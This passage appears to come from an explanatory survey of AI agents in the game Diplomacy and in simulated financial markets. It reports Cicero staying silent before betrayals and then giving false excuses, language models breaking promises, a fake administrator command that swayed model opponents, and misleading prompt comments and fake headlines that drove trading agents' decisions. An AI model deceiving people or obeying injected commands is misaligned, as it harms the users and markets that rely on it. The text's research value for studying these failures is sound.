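The first term is the player's expected score, given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ. In the second, τᵢ is the anchor, an imitation policy that predicts what a human would do in that position. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

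D(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more weight on actions that humans rarely choose. The number λ sets the price of straying. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best choice is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the expected score of action a. Suppose humans choose action A 80% of the time and action B 20%, but B is slightly better, with an expected score of 17% against 15%.

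| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.001 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

The agent imitates humans when λ is large. As λ gets small, it takes the better action even when the gain is slight, and human habits matter only when two actions are nearly equal in value. Actions are often nearly equal when players must coordinate. If attacking and supporting at Munich are worth about the same to France, the anchor to human play makes the agent favor the action a human partner would expect.

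Jacob and colleagues tested several values of λ in no-press Diplomacy. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. With λ at 0.001, it scored slightly higher than search without an anchor and predicted human orders better.

The gain in playing strength was smaller in a mixed pool of eight agents, where piKL averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for regret matching on the same networks. That pool contained no DORA agents, and both piKL and regret matching chose among candidate actions that an imitation policy had proposed. The candidate list may have kept even regret matching, which had no anchor, fairly close to human play.

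### Diplodocus and the human tournament

People differ in how closely they follow habit, so a single λ is a crude model of them. Diplodocus, presented by Bakhtin and colleagues in 2022, draws a new λ for each player in every round of its search, choosing from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It therefore models the other players as a mixture of types, from near-imitators to strong players who care little about convention. Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001, so habit has almost no influence on them, except on the first turn, when a higher value keeps its openings more varied and more human.

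The team also used the penalty during self-play training, with a fixed anchor, so the value network could learn what positions are worth among strong players who still play recognizably like humans. The team trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, with different values of λ.

The team then ran a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Four agents played 50 games each, and each game had one agent and six humans. The humans knew that an AI was playing but not which power it controlled, and their pay did not depend on their results.

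| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot (retrained) | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The ranks come from a rating that also accounts for opponents' strength and the power each participant played. They include only participants who played at least five games.

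Having the wrong conventions took away DORA's advantage, but it still played about as well as the average human. The gap between DORA and Diplodocus is too large to put down to chance, but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could be chance, as the authors acknowledge. BRBot assumes that everyone else imitates humans exactly, so the tournament is good evidence for using human data but weak evidence for Diplodocus's more elaborate model of human players.

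Diplodocus had a much clearer lead in games among programs, with 28% to 29% against 18% for BRBot. But five of the eight baseline agents in that test used the same kind of anchored search as Diplodocus, so the result shows that its model of the other players works well when most of them resemble that model.

Three experts reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent but disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak. Their comments on DORA fit the scores better. One expert wrote that DORA seemed to misjudge what humans were likely to do and did not account for their vindictiveness. In one game as Turkey, it kept leaving itself open to Russia as if no attack would come.

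### Adding conversation

Cicero, which Meta published in *Science* in 2022, played the full game with negotiation in English. It first forecast players' orders with an imitation model trained on their messages as well as the board. If Germany had just promised to help England in Sweden, for example, the model could give that order a higher probability. Because a promise might be false, a piKL-type search then adjusted the forecasts for what each player stood to gain. Cicero chose its own orders in the same way, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan.

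In an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, note that this result does not show whether Cicero succeeded because of its conversation or its strategy.

In a first experiment of 180 games, Cicero played all seven powers, only three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent Cicero's normal messages, only its messages about moves and alliances, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message gained a player 0.2 more supply centers than random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 supply centers.

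This is good evidence that Cicero does not need conversation to coordinate with copies of itself, but weaker evidence about conversation with people. Copies of one agent already choose moves in the same way, so they can predict most of what a message would contain. A message could matter more with a human partner, who might have a different plan in mind.

The researchers therefore also ran 24 games with two to four humans in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good, but it won 20.

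Humans were better than Cicero at changing other players' minds. Before each negotiation, the humans recorded the orders they planned to give, and the researchers logged Cicero's plans. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the other player then gave a suggested order that was not in their original plan. Humans persuaded other humans in 21.1% of attempts, and Cicero persuaded humans in 10.9%.

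The players knew that some opponents were programs and had become fairly good at spotting them by the end of a game. Some may have ignored suggestions because they thought a program had made them. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from humans. Yet a software check found that Cicero broke its commitments less often than humans did, though about half the broken commitments the check reported were false alarms.

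### What expert players noticed later

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, described some of the agents' more unusual play in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising AI behavior (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Experienced players usually build armies as Germany, because fleets can't do much to defend the country. Diplodocus built fleets and attacked Scandinavia, which left its border with France weak. In another game, as England, it gave up its entire homeland, and with it the ability to build new units, to take positions that were easier to hold. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a strong position.

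Diplodocus could also use orders as signals. Playing Italy, it took one of Zijlstra's home centers in Austria, which players normally read as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units that needed no support, which Zijlstra took as an offer to cooperate. He accepted, left himself slightly exposed, and suffered a crippling attack. The trick required both players to read the orders the same way, and Diplodocus had learned from its anchor how humans read them.

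Cicero gained a similar advantage from silence. Its messages had to match its plans, and a filter blocked any that would hurt its position. When it was about to betray someone, the filter could reject every honest message, so Cicero sent nothing. In the next round it often apologized for not having seen the other player's message in time, as human players do. Zijlstra recalled that the excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it on the same person more than once.

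These are one expert's recollections, and Dharna and colleagues chose them because they were surprising, so they don't show how often such moves succeeded. They do show that the agents' forecasts depended on how people usually played. The German fleet strategy worked because most French players saw no threat in it and didn't attack the weak border. Zijlstra now uses a milder form of it, aiming for safe areas such as Scandinavia when he is under attack, but he still considers the full opening too risky. If more people used it, it would become riskier because French players would learn to attack, while an agent anchored to older games would keep expecting them not to.

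## How well do language models play Diplomacy?

The Diplomacy agents of 2019 to 2022, including Cicero, chose their orders using neural networks and search built for the game. Researchers have since had general-purpose language models play the whole game, which involves reading a description of the board, negotiating, and writing orders. The scores below all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

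### From the board to the orders

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness that lets any language model play the full game without special training. The harness turns the board into text that lists, for each unit, the neighboring provinces, the nearest enemy units, and the nearest supply centers that the player doesn't own, with the shortest route to each. The harness also gives the model everyone's earlier orders, the model's own goals and its private diary.

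A turn starts with three rounds of negotiation. In each round, all the players write their messages at the same time, either to one player or to everyone, so nobody can answer a message until the next round. Each model then writes a diary entry that records the deals it made, whether it intends to keep them, and what it plans to do. It also rates every other player on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. The prompt includes a warning that the model won't see the full negotiation when it chooses its orders, so it may lose track of a deal it left out of the diary.

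Finally, the model writes its orders. If it takes more than 30 seconds or gives an order that the game rejects, the harness tries again, and if that fails, it makes the unit hold its position. The prompt lists each unit's possible moves and the ways the player's own units can support each other. It leaves out support for other players' units, which the model has to work out from the map.

### Scores against six weak opponents

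Duffy and colleagues score a game by adding three numbers:

score = years survived + supply centers at the end + years left over after a win

Games stop in 1925. The published scores fit this formula if 1900 counts as year 0. A player who survives to the end with 10 centers scores 25 + 10 = 35. A player who wins in 1920 with 18 centers scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model with 24 billion parameters.

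| Model playing France | Average score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | ±3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 | ±3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | ±2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 | ±2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 | ±2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 | ±2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 | ±2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 | ±1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 | ±1.0 |

Survival alone is worth 25 points. If Gemma always survived and never won, its score means it averaged between four and five centers at the end, compared with the three that France starts with. By the same reasoning, o3 averaged about 16. The large models clearly beat the small ones, but the error margins of the top six overlap.

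These scores measure how well a model playing France takes advantage of six copies of one weak player. France was also a favorable seat in the Cicero experiments. A model that does well here might do badly among six strong players, as DORA and SearchBot did when their opponents changed.

The models also made many basic mistakes. The game rejected 6% to 14% of their orders. Most models made more errors as they gained units, though o3 hardly did. Many of the smaller models ordered their units to hold more than half the time. Some of those holds may have come from the harness, which substitutes a hold when a model fails to give a valid order.

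Duffy and colleagues also compared o3 and Kimi-K2 without negotiation, and o3 led by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 in the full game. They suggest that friendly relations had made o3 reluctant to attack its allies. The evidence for this is weak because, although only the lead without negotiation is statistically significant, the difference between the two leads is small enough to be chance.

### Replaying one turn

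Full games require a lot of text, and their results vary widely. Critical State Analysis, a method from Duffy and colleagues, saves the position at an important moment and replays that turn 30 to 120 times with something changed. This uses about one-eightieth as much text as the same number of full games.

They used it to find out which prompts reduced failed orders. Repeating the possible moves in a short list helped, and so did leaving out the record of earlier orders, which the models tended to copy. An explanation of support with 12 examples also helped, but mostly with ordinary moves, and support orders hardly improved.

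In another experiment, every other player considered Turkey an enemy. Mistral-Small played all six opponents, and Turkey had one turn of negotiation to win them over. Lies worked in 11% of attempts, and a fake administrator command to obey Turkey worked in 31%. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy achieved little. In the AAAI conference version, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) limit their warning about manipulation to Mistral-Small and possibly other models.

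An attempt counted as a success if the other player stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. The experiment didn't measure whether that player also stopped attacking. More generally, replaying a single turn can show whether orders are valid or whether a message changes someone's mind, but not whether a betrayal has helped the betrayer five game years later.

### Broken promises

To test whether models keep their promises, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the promises France made and compare them with France's next orders. The table shows the share of promises each model broke over eight games.

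| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay out of a conflict | 10% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| To protect or not to attack | 19% | 34% | 29% | 49% |
| To join an attack | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| To support a unit | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models understood which promises would limit their options and broke those most often. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to keep. A player can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, which many of these models did anyway. To keep a promise of support, it has to write a valid order that names the ally's exact move, and the prompt doesn't list such orders. GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so the broken-promise rates for attacks and support include both betrayal and incompetence.

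Incompetence is a less likely explanation when a model attacks a player it promised not to attack. Kimi-K2 differs most from Gemini in how often it does this, while their rates for joint attacks and support are similar, so Kimi-K2 probably did betray other players more often. The diaries could help settle the question because they record whether a model meant to keep its word, but the published rates are based only on comparing messages with orders.

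### Do the models forecast each other's orders?

The harness has no step where models predict the other players' orders, so its scores don't separate bad forecasts from bad plans. The closest available measure of forecasting is how often two players rate their relationship the same way. Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek matched the other player's rating 60% to 70% of the time, while GPT-4o gave a lower rating than it received in more than 40% of cases. But most relationships start as neutral, so agreement is easy at first, and France can know that Italy is friendly without knowing where Italy's army will go.

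Duffy and colleagues also describe two games in which Kimi-K2 seemed to adjust to its opponent. As France, it bullied an Italy played by Devstral-Small, got what it demanded, and later invaded anyway. As Turkey, it gave up Constantinople to a Russia played by o3, although it could have defended the city, and Russia eliminated it in 1905. Kimi-K2 may have recognized that o3 was the stronger player. But its behavior could also have differed because its country and position were different in each game, and two chosen examples aren't enough to rule that out.

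Critical State Analysis could directly test whether a model's weakness is in forecasting or planning. In half of the replays, the model would write down the orders it expects from each player before choosing its own. In the other half, it would see the orders the other players actually gave. If its play improved greatly when it saw those orders, the problem was forecasting, but if it still wrote invalid orders and missed obvious attacks, the problem was planning.

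### One turn in Spring 1901

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, a set of planning tests and games for language models, give an example in which both went wrong. On the first turn, Germany asked Austria to support its army's move from Berlin to Silesia, and Austria agreed. They then gave these orders:

| Austria | Germany |
|---|---|
| Army in Budapest moves to Galicia | Fleet in Kiel moves to Denmark |
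| Army in Vienna moves to Tyrolia | Army in Berlin supports the fleet in Kiel |
| Fleet in Trieste holds | Army in Munich moves to Burgundy |

Germany and Austria had agreed that Germany would make the move and Austria would support it, but neither did. Even if one had kept the deal, the other would still have broken it.

The deal was also impossible, because a unit can support a move only into a province it could enter itself, and none of Austria's units starts next to Silesia. Neither player seems to have checked the map. Germany then wasted its Berlin army's turn by ordering it to help the Kiel fleet hold its position while ordering that fleet to leave. Germany gave both orders, so it could have avoided this mistake without predicting what any other player would do.

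### Planning without opponents who plan

To test planning largely separately from forecasting, Yao and colleagues had one model play France against six countries that never moved. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, had 20 game years to win. o1-preview won in 7 years, o1 in 10 and GPT-4o in 16, compared with 8 for a human. The other seven models failed to win, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which finished with only nine supply centers. Most of these models therefore played badly even when they had no opponents' moves to forecast.

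The support orders in their larger games suggest the same conclusion. Two to five agents shared the seven countries, so some agents ran more than one. Over 12 games with negotiation, o1, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave 1,424 orders to support attacks by their own units and only 42 to support attacks by someone else's. About 27% of the orders supporting their own attacks succeeded, even though the models controlled both units, compared with 21% of those supporting someone else's.

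Negotiation seemed to hurt o1. In games with two, three, four and five agents, it finished with 27, 20, 17 and 15 supply centers without negotiation, and with 15, 10, 10 and 4 with it. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conversations disrupted o1's reasoning. However, a larger share of its moves succeeded in the games with negotiation, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The other players could also talk to each other, and they may have combined against the strongest player. There was only one game per setting, which is too few to tell these explanations apart. GPT-4o did better with negotiation in some settings and worse in others.

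### DipLLM chooses for one unit at a time

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model specifically for the version without negotiation. Instead of comparing whole combinations of orders, DipLLM chooses an order for one unit, adds it to the prompt, and moves on to the next:

π(a₁, a₂, …, a_D) = π(a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁) × … × π(a_D | a₁, …, a_D₋₁)

Here a₁ to a_D are the orders for the player's D units. The training target is a piKL policy, which gives each combination of orders a weight based on its expected score and on how likely a human is to choose it.

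Suppose a player has two armies next to Munich, and each can attack or support the other. The weights are 6 for "first attacks, second supports", 2 for the reverse, and 1 each for "both attack" and "both support". The first army then attacks with probability (6 + 1)/10 = 70%. If it attacks, the second supports it with probability 6/7. The product is 60%, which matches the best combination's share of the total weight. Xu and colleagues prove that this always works, so in principle, choosing orders one unit at a time loses nothing.

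DipLLM chooses orders for a player's own units one at a time, so it can coordinate the second army's order with the first's. But allies choose their own armies' orders, so DipLLM can only learn what other players usually do. As with other methods of this kind, the proof that the policy approaches an equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games.

Xu and colleagues made DipLLM by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on games played by DipNet. A piKL search estimated the value of the actions in those games. For their comparison with DipNet, they trained DipLLM on up to 500 games. They say DipLLM used 1.5% of the data that Cicero needed, but they estimated the amount of Cicero's data from the number of processors it used. The 1.5% figure also leaves out the human games used to train DipNet, without which DipLLM would have had no training data.

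In a pool of five agents that could not negotiate, DipLLM scored 23.0%, Cicero without its search scored 20.8%, and DORA, also without search, scored 5.7%. The result shows that DipLLM's network chooses better orders than Cicero's network alone, but the pool did not include the full version of Cicero, with search and messages, that played in the human league.

Xu and colleagues also report that DipLLM won more than an equal share of games against Cicero with search. Another of their tables conflicts with this, showing that DipLLM without search won 13.1% of games against six opponents, below the equal share of 14.3%. The table lists the opponent as Cicero, but the text lists it as DipNet. Cicero seems more likely, because elsewhere DipLLM won 25.2% of games against DipNet.

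DipLLM had a far larger lead over general-purpose models. In a pool with o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, it scored 60.7%, and the best of the others scored 16.3%.

### Cooperate to Compete

Simultaneous moves are only part of what makes Diplomacy hard. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler conquest game based on Risk, in which four players each try to capture two secret regions. They can negotiate in private and break their promises. Players take turns, and the game pauses while two of them talk. A player helps an ally by placing troops directly on the ally's territory, so the help doesn't depend on the ally's next move.

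The game tests bargaining and trust without requiring players to match a hidden order. Humans won 41.5% of 82 games, each played against three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% from the same starting positions, and a mixed group of six models averaged 22.0%. Models in this group kept about 70% of their agreements and humans kept 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini kept 78%, significantly more than humans.

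Negotiation clearly mattered, since on a larger set of positions the mixed group won 22.2% of games normally and 12.3% when the tested player could not negotiate. These results show that models from early 2026 could bargain about as successfully as the human volunteers, most of whom were presumably new to the game. They don't show whether the same models could coordinate a supported attack in Diplomacy.

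### How much depends on the harness?

Changing a few lines of a model's instructions can affect its results as much as switching to a better model. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts, and the last one reduced the share of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds from 58.9% to 24.1%. With that prompt, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three. Aggression may work mainly because the opponents are passive. If all seven players received the same prompt, at most one could win each game.

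The way the harness asks for orders also affects results. Xu and colleagues found that an untrained Llama 3 8B scored 0.2% against six DipNets when it chose all its orders at once and 9.9% when it chose for one unit at a time. Training raised the unit-by-unit score to 29.4%, but training without that method reached only 0.8%. In SPIN-Bench, GPT-4o beat the six motionless countries with the full prompt but failed to win within 20 game years without the instructions to reason step by step.

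In the game used in *Cooperate to Compete*, the choice of model affected the win rate roughly twice as much as the best prompt did. Telling the mixed group of models to deceive when necessary raised its win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%, while replacing the mixed group with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the win rate from 22.0% to 44.6%.

Even the standard prompt in the Duffy harness tells players to expand aggressively and avoid holding, so the scores don't show how models would play if given only the rules. The board description may also contain errors. The paper's example lists Tyrolia as a free supply center, but Tyrolia has no supply center on the standard map, so a model that relied on this would move a unit there without gaining one.

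Comparisons within one harness are still informative because every model faces the same obstacles, and prompt wording alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between o3 and Gemma. Small gaps are less reliable, since weaker models gained the most from better prompts and a different prompt could reorder models with similar scores.

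## What happens when many AI agents trade in one market?

A stock exchange may have thousands of traders, whose orders move the price. Unlike the seven players in Diplomacy, who can see each other's pieces, these traders see little of one another except that price. A trading agent therefore has to forecast a price that depends partly on what other agents, including copies of itself, are about to do.

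### Backtests and price impact

Developers usually test a trading agent with a backtest, which replays past prices, lets the agent buy and sell at them, and adds up its profit. The agent's trades change its own cash and holdings but not the prices. A backtest is therefore a non-reactive closed-loop test, like a driving simulator that replays recorded traffic.

A backtest can be accurate for one small trader and badly wrong for many. Suppose an agent finds a signal that a share is worth 10 basis points more than its price (a basis point is 0.01%), and each order to buy raises the price by half a point. If n copies of the agent buy at the same moment and all pay the resulting price, each gains

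10 − 0.5n

basis points once the price settles at the share's value.

| Copies trading | Rise in price | Gain per copy | Gain in the backtest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 15 | −5 | 10 |

Twenty copies use up the whole signal. Thirty push the price above the share's value, and each loses 5 points when it falls back.

The number of copies needed to use up the signal depends on how orders affect prices. The example assumes that every order adds the same amount to the price. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a simulation study of AI-run investment accounts, uses a rule from research on real trading, in which the effect on price grows with the square root of the total order. Under that rule, 20 copies would raise the price by only 2.2 points, and it would take 400 to use up the signal.

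Many published tests leave out even simpler costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of language-model trading systems and found that only 47 stated their transaction costs, and only 47 explained how the agent's orders would turn into trades. Subtracting a fixed cost per trade also doesn't account for the effect of many copies trading at once, because each copy's cost depends on the adoption share, which can't be inferred from past prices.

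Some researchers instead test agents on live prices, which a model can't have seen in training. In *AI-Trader* (2025), the best of six language-model agents returned 9.56% on US stocks, while a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 returned 1.87%. On Chinese stocks, none of the six beat the 1.65% return of the SSE 50 index. Even a clear success in such a test is weak evidence about what would happen if 10,000 accounts ran the winning agent.

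### Language models in a double auction

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when the two meet. Most large stock exchanges work this way. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that human traders who each know only what the good is worth to them can approach the competitive price, at which as many people want to buy as want to sell.

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated Smith's experiment with language-model agents. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one unit per round. The buyers' values ran from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and the sellers' costs covered the same range. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers can trade without losing money, and six trades between them capture all $7.50 of the possible gains.

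Each market ran for five rounds. Up to 300 times per round, the harness picked an agent at random and let it make an offer. If the offer met the best one on the other side, the two agents traded immediately. If it only improved on the best offer from its own side, it became that side's new best offer. The agents saw all earlier offers but not each other's values. The table shows the fifth round, averaged over ten runs for each model.

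| | Trades | Average price | Spread of prices around $2.00 | Share of gains captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| Smith's human traders | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |

The humans' prices moved steadily closer to $2.00, with the spread falling from 11.8% in the first round to 3.5% in the last. Only the smallest model showed the same pattern, with its spread falling from 27.6% to 11.7%. GPT-5.4's agents often improved their offers one cent at a time and never closed the gap. Holding out for a better price can make sense for one trader, but when everyone does it, the round ends before profitable trades take place.

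The agents made their offers one at a time and could see the current best bid and ask, so simultaneous moves did not cause this failure. The prompts told agents to maximize profit without saying how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading, and a different instruction might have helped. The human figures seem to come from a single session. Still, the gap in the spread of prices is large and persisted through all five rounds with all three models.

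### Bubbles

In Ouyang and Sui's *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), each agent started with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. In each of 20 periods, all the agents submitted their orders simultaneously, and the market then set the single price at which the most shares could change hands.

A share paid either 0.4 or 1.0 per period with equal probability, or 0.7 on average, and cash earned 5% interest. The share's fundamental value, which is what its payments are worth, is therefore

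0.7 / 0.05 = 14

because a share bought at 14 earns the same 5% as cash. A fixed payout for each share at the end kept this value from declining over time. Any lasting price well above 14 was a bubble.

Ouyang and Sui used 14 language models. Some markets had 20 agents running the same model, and others had 24 agents split evenly between two models. The agents forecast future prices mostly from recent changes, and they tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost, as human investors do. Unlike many human investors, they traded consistently on their own forecasts. They traded more when their forecasts differed more.

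During bubbles, the agents' written reasoning more often described buying because the price was rising and planning to sell before it fell. Ouyang and Sui then changed the prompts, and bubbles were smaller when the instructions discouraged such habits and larger when they encouraged them. This is good evidence that the habits contribute to bubbles, but it also means a bubble's size depends partly on how a researcher words the prompt.

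The rewards may have encouraged agents to follow the crowd. Each agent forecast the price for the current period and for 2, 5 and 10 periods ahead, and earned 5 units for every forecast within 2.5 of the actual price. An agent that was always right would have earned more than 300 units from its forecasts, about twice the value of its starting cash and shares. As in Keynes's newspaper contest, agents could earn much of their money by predicting what the others would do, regardless of what the share was worth.

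### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Traders who think alike can make prices more accurate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in one share whose true value began at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random. The rest all used the same language model and received a signal of the share's fair value. With all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as the proportion of language-model traders rose from zero to 100%.

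The models differed mainly in how much they traded when the price was wrong. With no random traders left, the remaining error was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which placed the largest orders, and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which placed the smallest. Because the agents were given the fair value, the experiment tests whether they act on good information, not whether they can find it.

Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to every agent's prompt in each round, all claiming that the fair-value signal was 25% to 30% too high. If the signal is 120 and the price is 100, an agent should buy, but one that believes the comments will value the share below 100 and sell. In a market with only language-model traders, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times that in a market of random traders. When the comments were harmless and mixed, the models traded in the right direction every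 time.

The phrase "better models" in the title refers to a separate experiment. Seven models each answered 64 trading scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each answer that simply corrected a wrong price, then measured how closely the remaining parts matched between models. Pairs of more capable models matched more closely, but pairs from the same company did not match significantly more closely than other pairs. As with the correlated bar-goers, there is a limit to the benefit of larger numbers, because averaging any number of these models could reduce the variance of the remaining parts only from 0.021 to about 0.010.

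More capable models make a market riskier only if the behavior they share is wrong, as it was when they all read the same misleading comments, and if the correlation between them rises by more than each model's own errors shrink. The experiment shows that correlation rises with capability, but it does not show that total risk does. More capable models may also answer less randomly, which would raise the measured correlation even if their reasoning were no more alike. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so the pairs are not independent.

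Results from the market with misleading comments give some direct support for this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models that are better at following detailed arguments may be easier to mislead with them. But three models and three runs per condition are too few to establish a trend.

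### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much information a crowd of copies adds. In a prediction market, traders buy shares in possible answers, and the price of an answer serves as the crowd's estimate that it is right. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, traded on 50 questions with two possible answers each. The correlation between two copies' errors averaged 0.70. By the formula for correlated choices, ten such agents are worth

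10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4

independent forecasters, and adding more copies hardly changes the result. The market favored the right answer 67.6% of the time, while a single copy on its own was right 70.2% of the time. That difference is within the margin of error, but the nine extra forecasters clearly did not help much.

Mixing models from different developers raised the figure to about 2.2. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, raised it to about 2.

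Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model toward answers that people or other models prefer. They compared versions of another model, Tulu 3, before and after this step. The error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. The large version's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so the training improved individual forecasts but reduced the benefit of combining them.

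The estimate of 1.4 should not be applied directly to stock prices. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where copies of a model are especially likely to make the same mistake. Some questions are also harder than others, and even unrelated forecasters would tend to get the same hard ones wrong. Without a human crowd for comparison, it is unclear how much of the correlation is specific to language models.

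### What causes a crash?

Researchers disagree about whether the greater danger comes from agents sharing the same models or from automatic rules that make them sell at the same time. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) used a game-theoretic model to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe because traders use the same data, act quickly, and gain more from selling when others sell too. Kohli's simulation separates some of these causes.

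In that simulation, AI agents manage clients' holdings of 20 large US stocks, whose returns Kohli resampled from real daily returns between 1990 and 2022. Each agent gets its opinions about stocks from one of several AI providers. Most agents also follow automatic rules that are meant to protect the client. Half of them use a volatility target, which reduces holdings when prices start to swing more:

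fraction of normal holdings kept = target volatility / current volatility

This rule applies only when current volatility is above the target. Suppose the target is 12% and volatility rises to 16%. Every agent that follows the rule keeps 75% of its holdings and sells the rest. The sales push prices down, which may raise volatility to 18%, and these agents then cut their holdings to 67% of the original amount. Separately, 30% of the agents halve their holdings after a loss of more than 15%.

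Kohli measured tail liquidation, the five-day fall that the agents' own trading causes in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was 62 basis points when agents held 1% of the market, 141 when they held 5% and 216 when they held 15%. Agents that reacted immediately caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by agents with the same opinions that checked their holdings once a month on staggered dates.

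Several changes reduced this damage, but spreading clients among more AI providers did not.

| Change | Effect on tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one with 80% of clients | None (±5 points) |
| Strong random noise in agents' opinions | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading when it becomes heavy | −35% |
| Different risk settings for different agents | −52% |
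| Spread trades, cap and different settings together | −63% |

The 63% reduction thus required all three changes, and it had no measurable cost to clients. The best change depended on which trading rule the agents used. Varying the settings worked much better than slowing the trades when every agent used a volatility target, but slowing the trades worked better when every agent used the rule that sells after a loss.

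More providers made no difference because the agents' opinions were mostly about which stocks were better than others. An agent that dislikes one stock sells it and buys another, so shared opinions lead agents to buy the same stocks without taking much money out of the market. The number of providers did matter when one of them sent a false signal. A false pessimistic signal from a provider with 80% of clients lowered the market by 105 basis points, compared with 19 for a provider with 10%.

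Kohli also added the agents to replays of past crises. With 10% of the market, they deepened the 2020 crash by 858 basis points. But they made the 2008 low slightly shallower, because they sold early and bought back before prices reached the bottom. The danger in this model is greatest when prices fall quickly.

Kohli calibrated this simulation to real data where possible, but its agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and no large record of real AI agents' trades exists to check it against. Part of the result also follows from the design. Providers supply only opinions, and an agent's risk rules are the same whichever provider it uses, so adding providers cannot make the rules more varied. A real provider's model might also determine when an agent sells.

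The simulation by Ross and colleagues also differs in having only one stock, which helps explain the disagreement. Agents can't move their money into another stock, so a shared opinion affects the whole market. Kohli found something similar. Having more providers can protect against one provider's mistake, but it didn't help when every provider gave the same false signal. The market fell by 122 basis points with one dominant provider and by 128 with ten equal ones.

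### Language models that decide to sell

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) let language models decide whether to sell. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash on a single holding. All three sold the entire holding after one fake headline.

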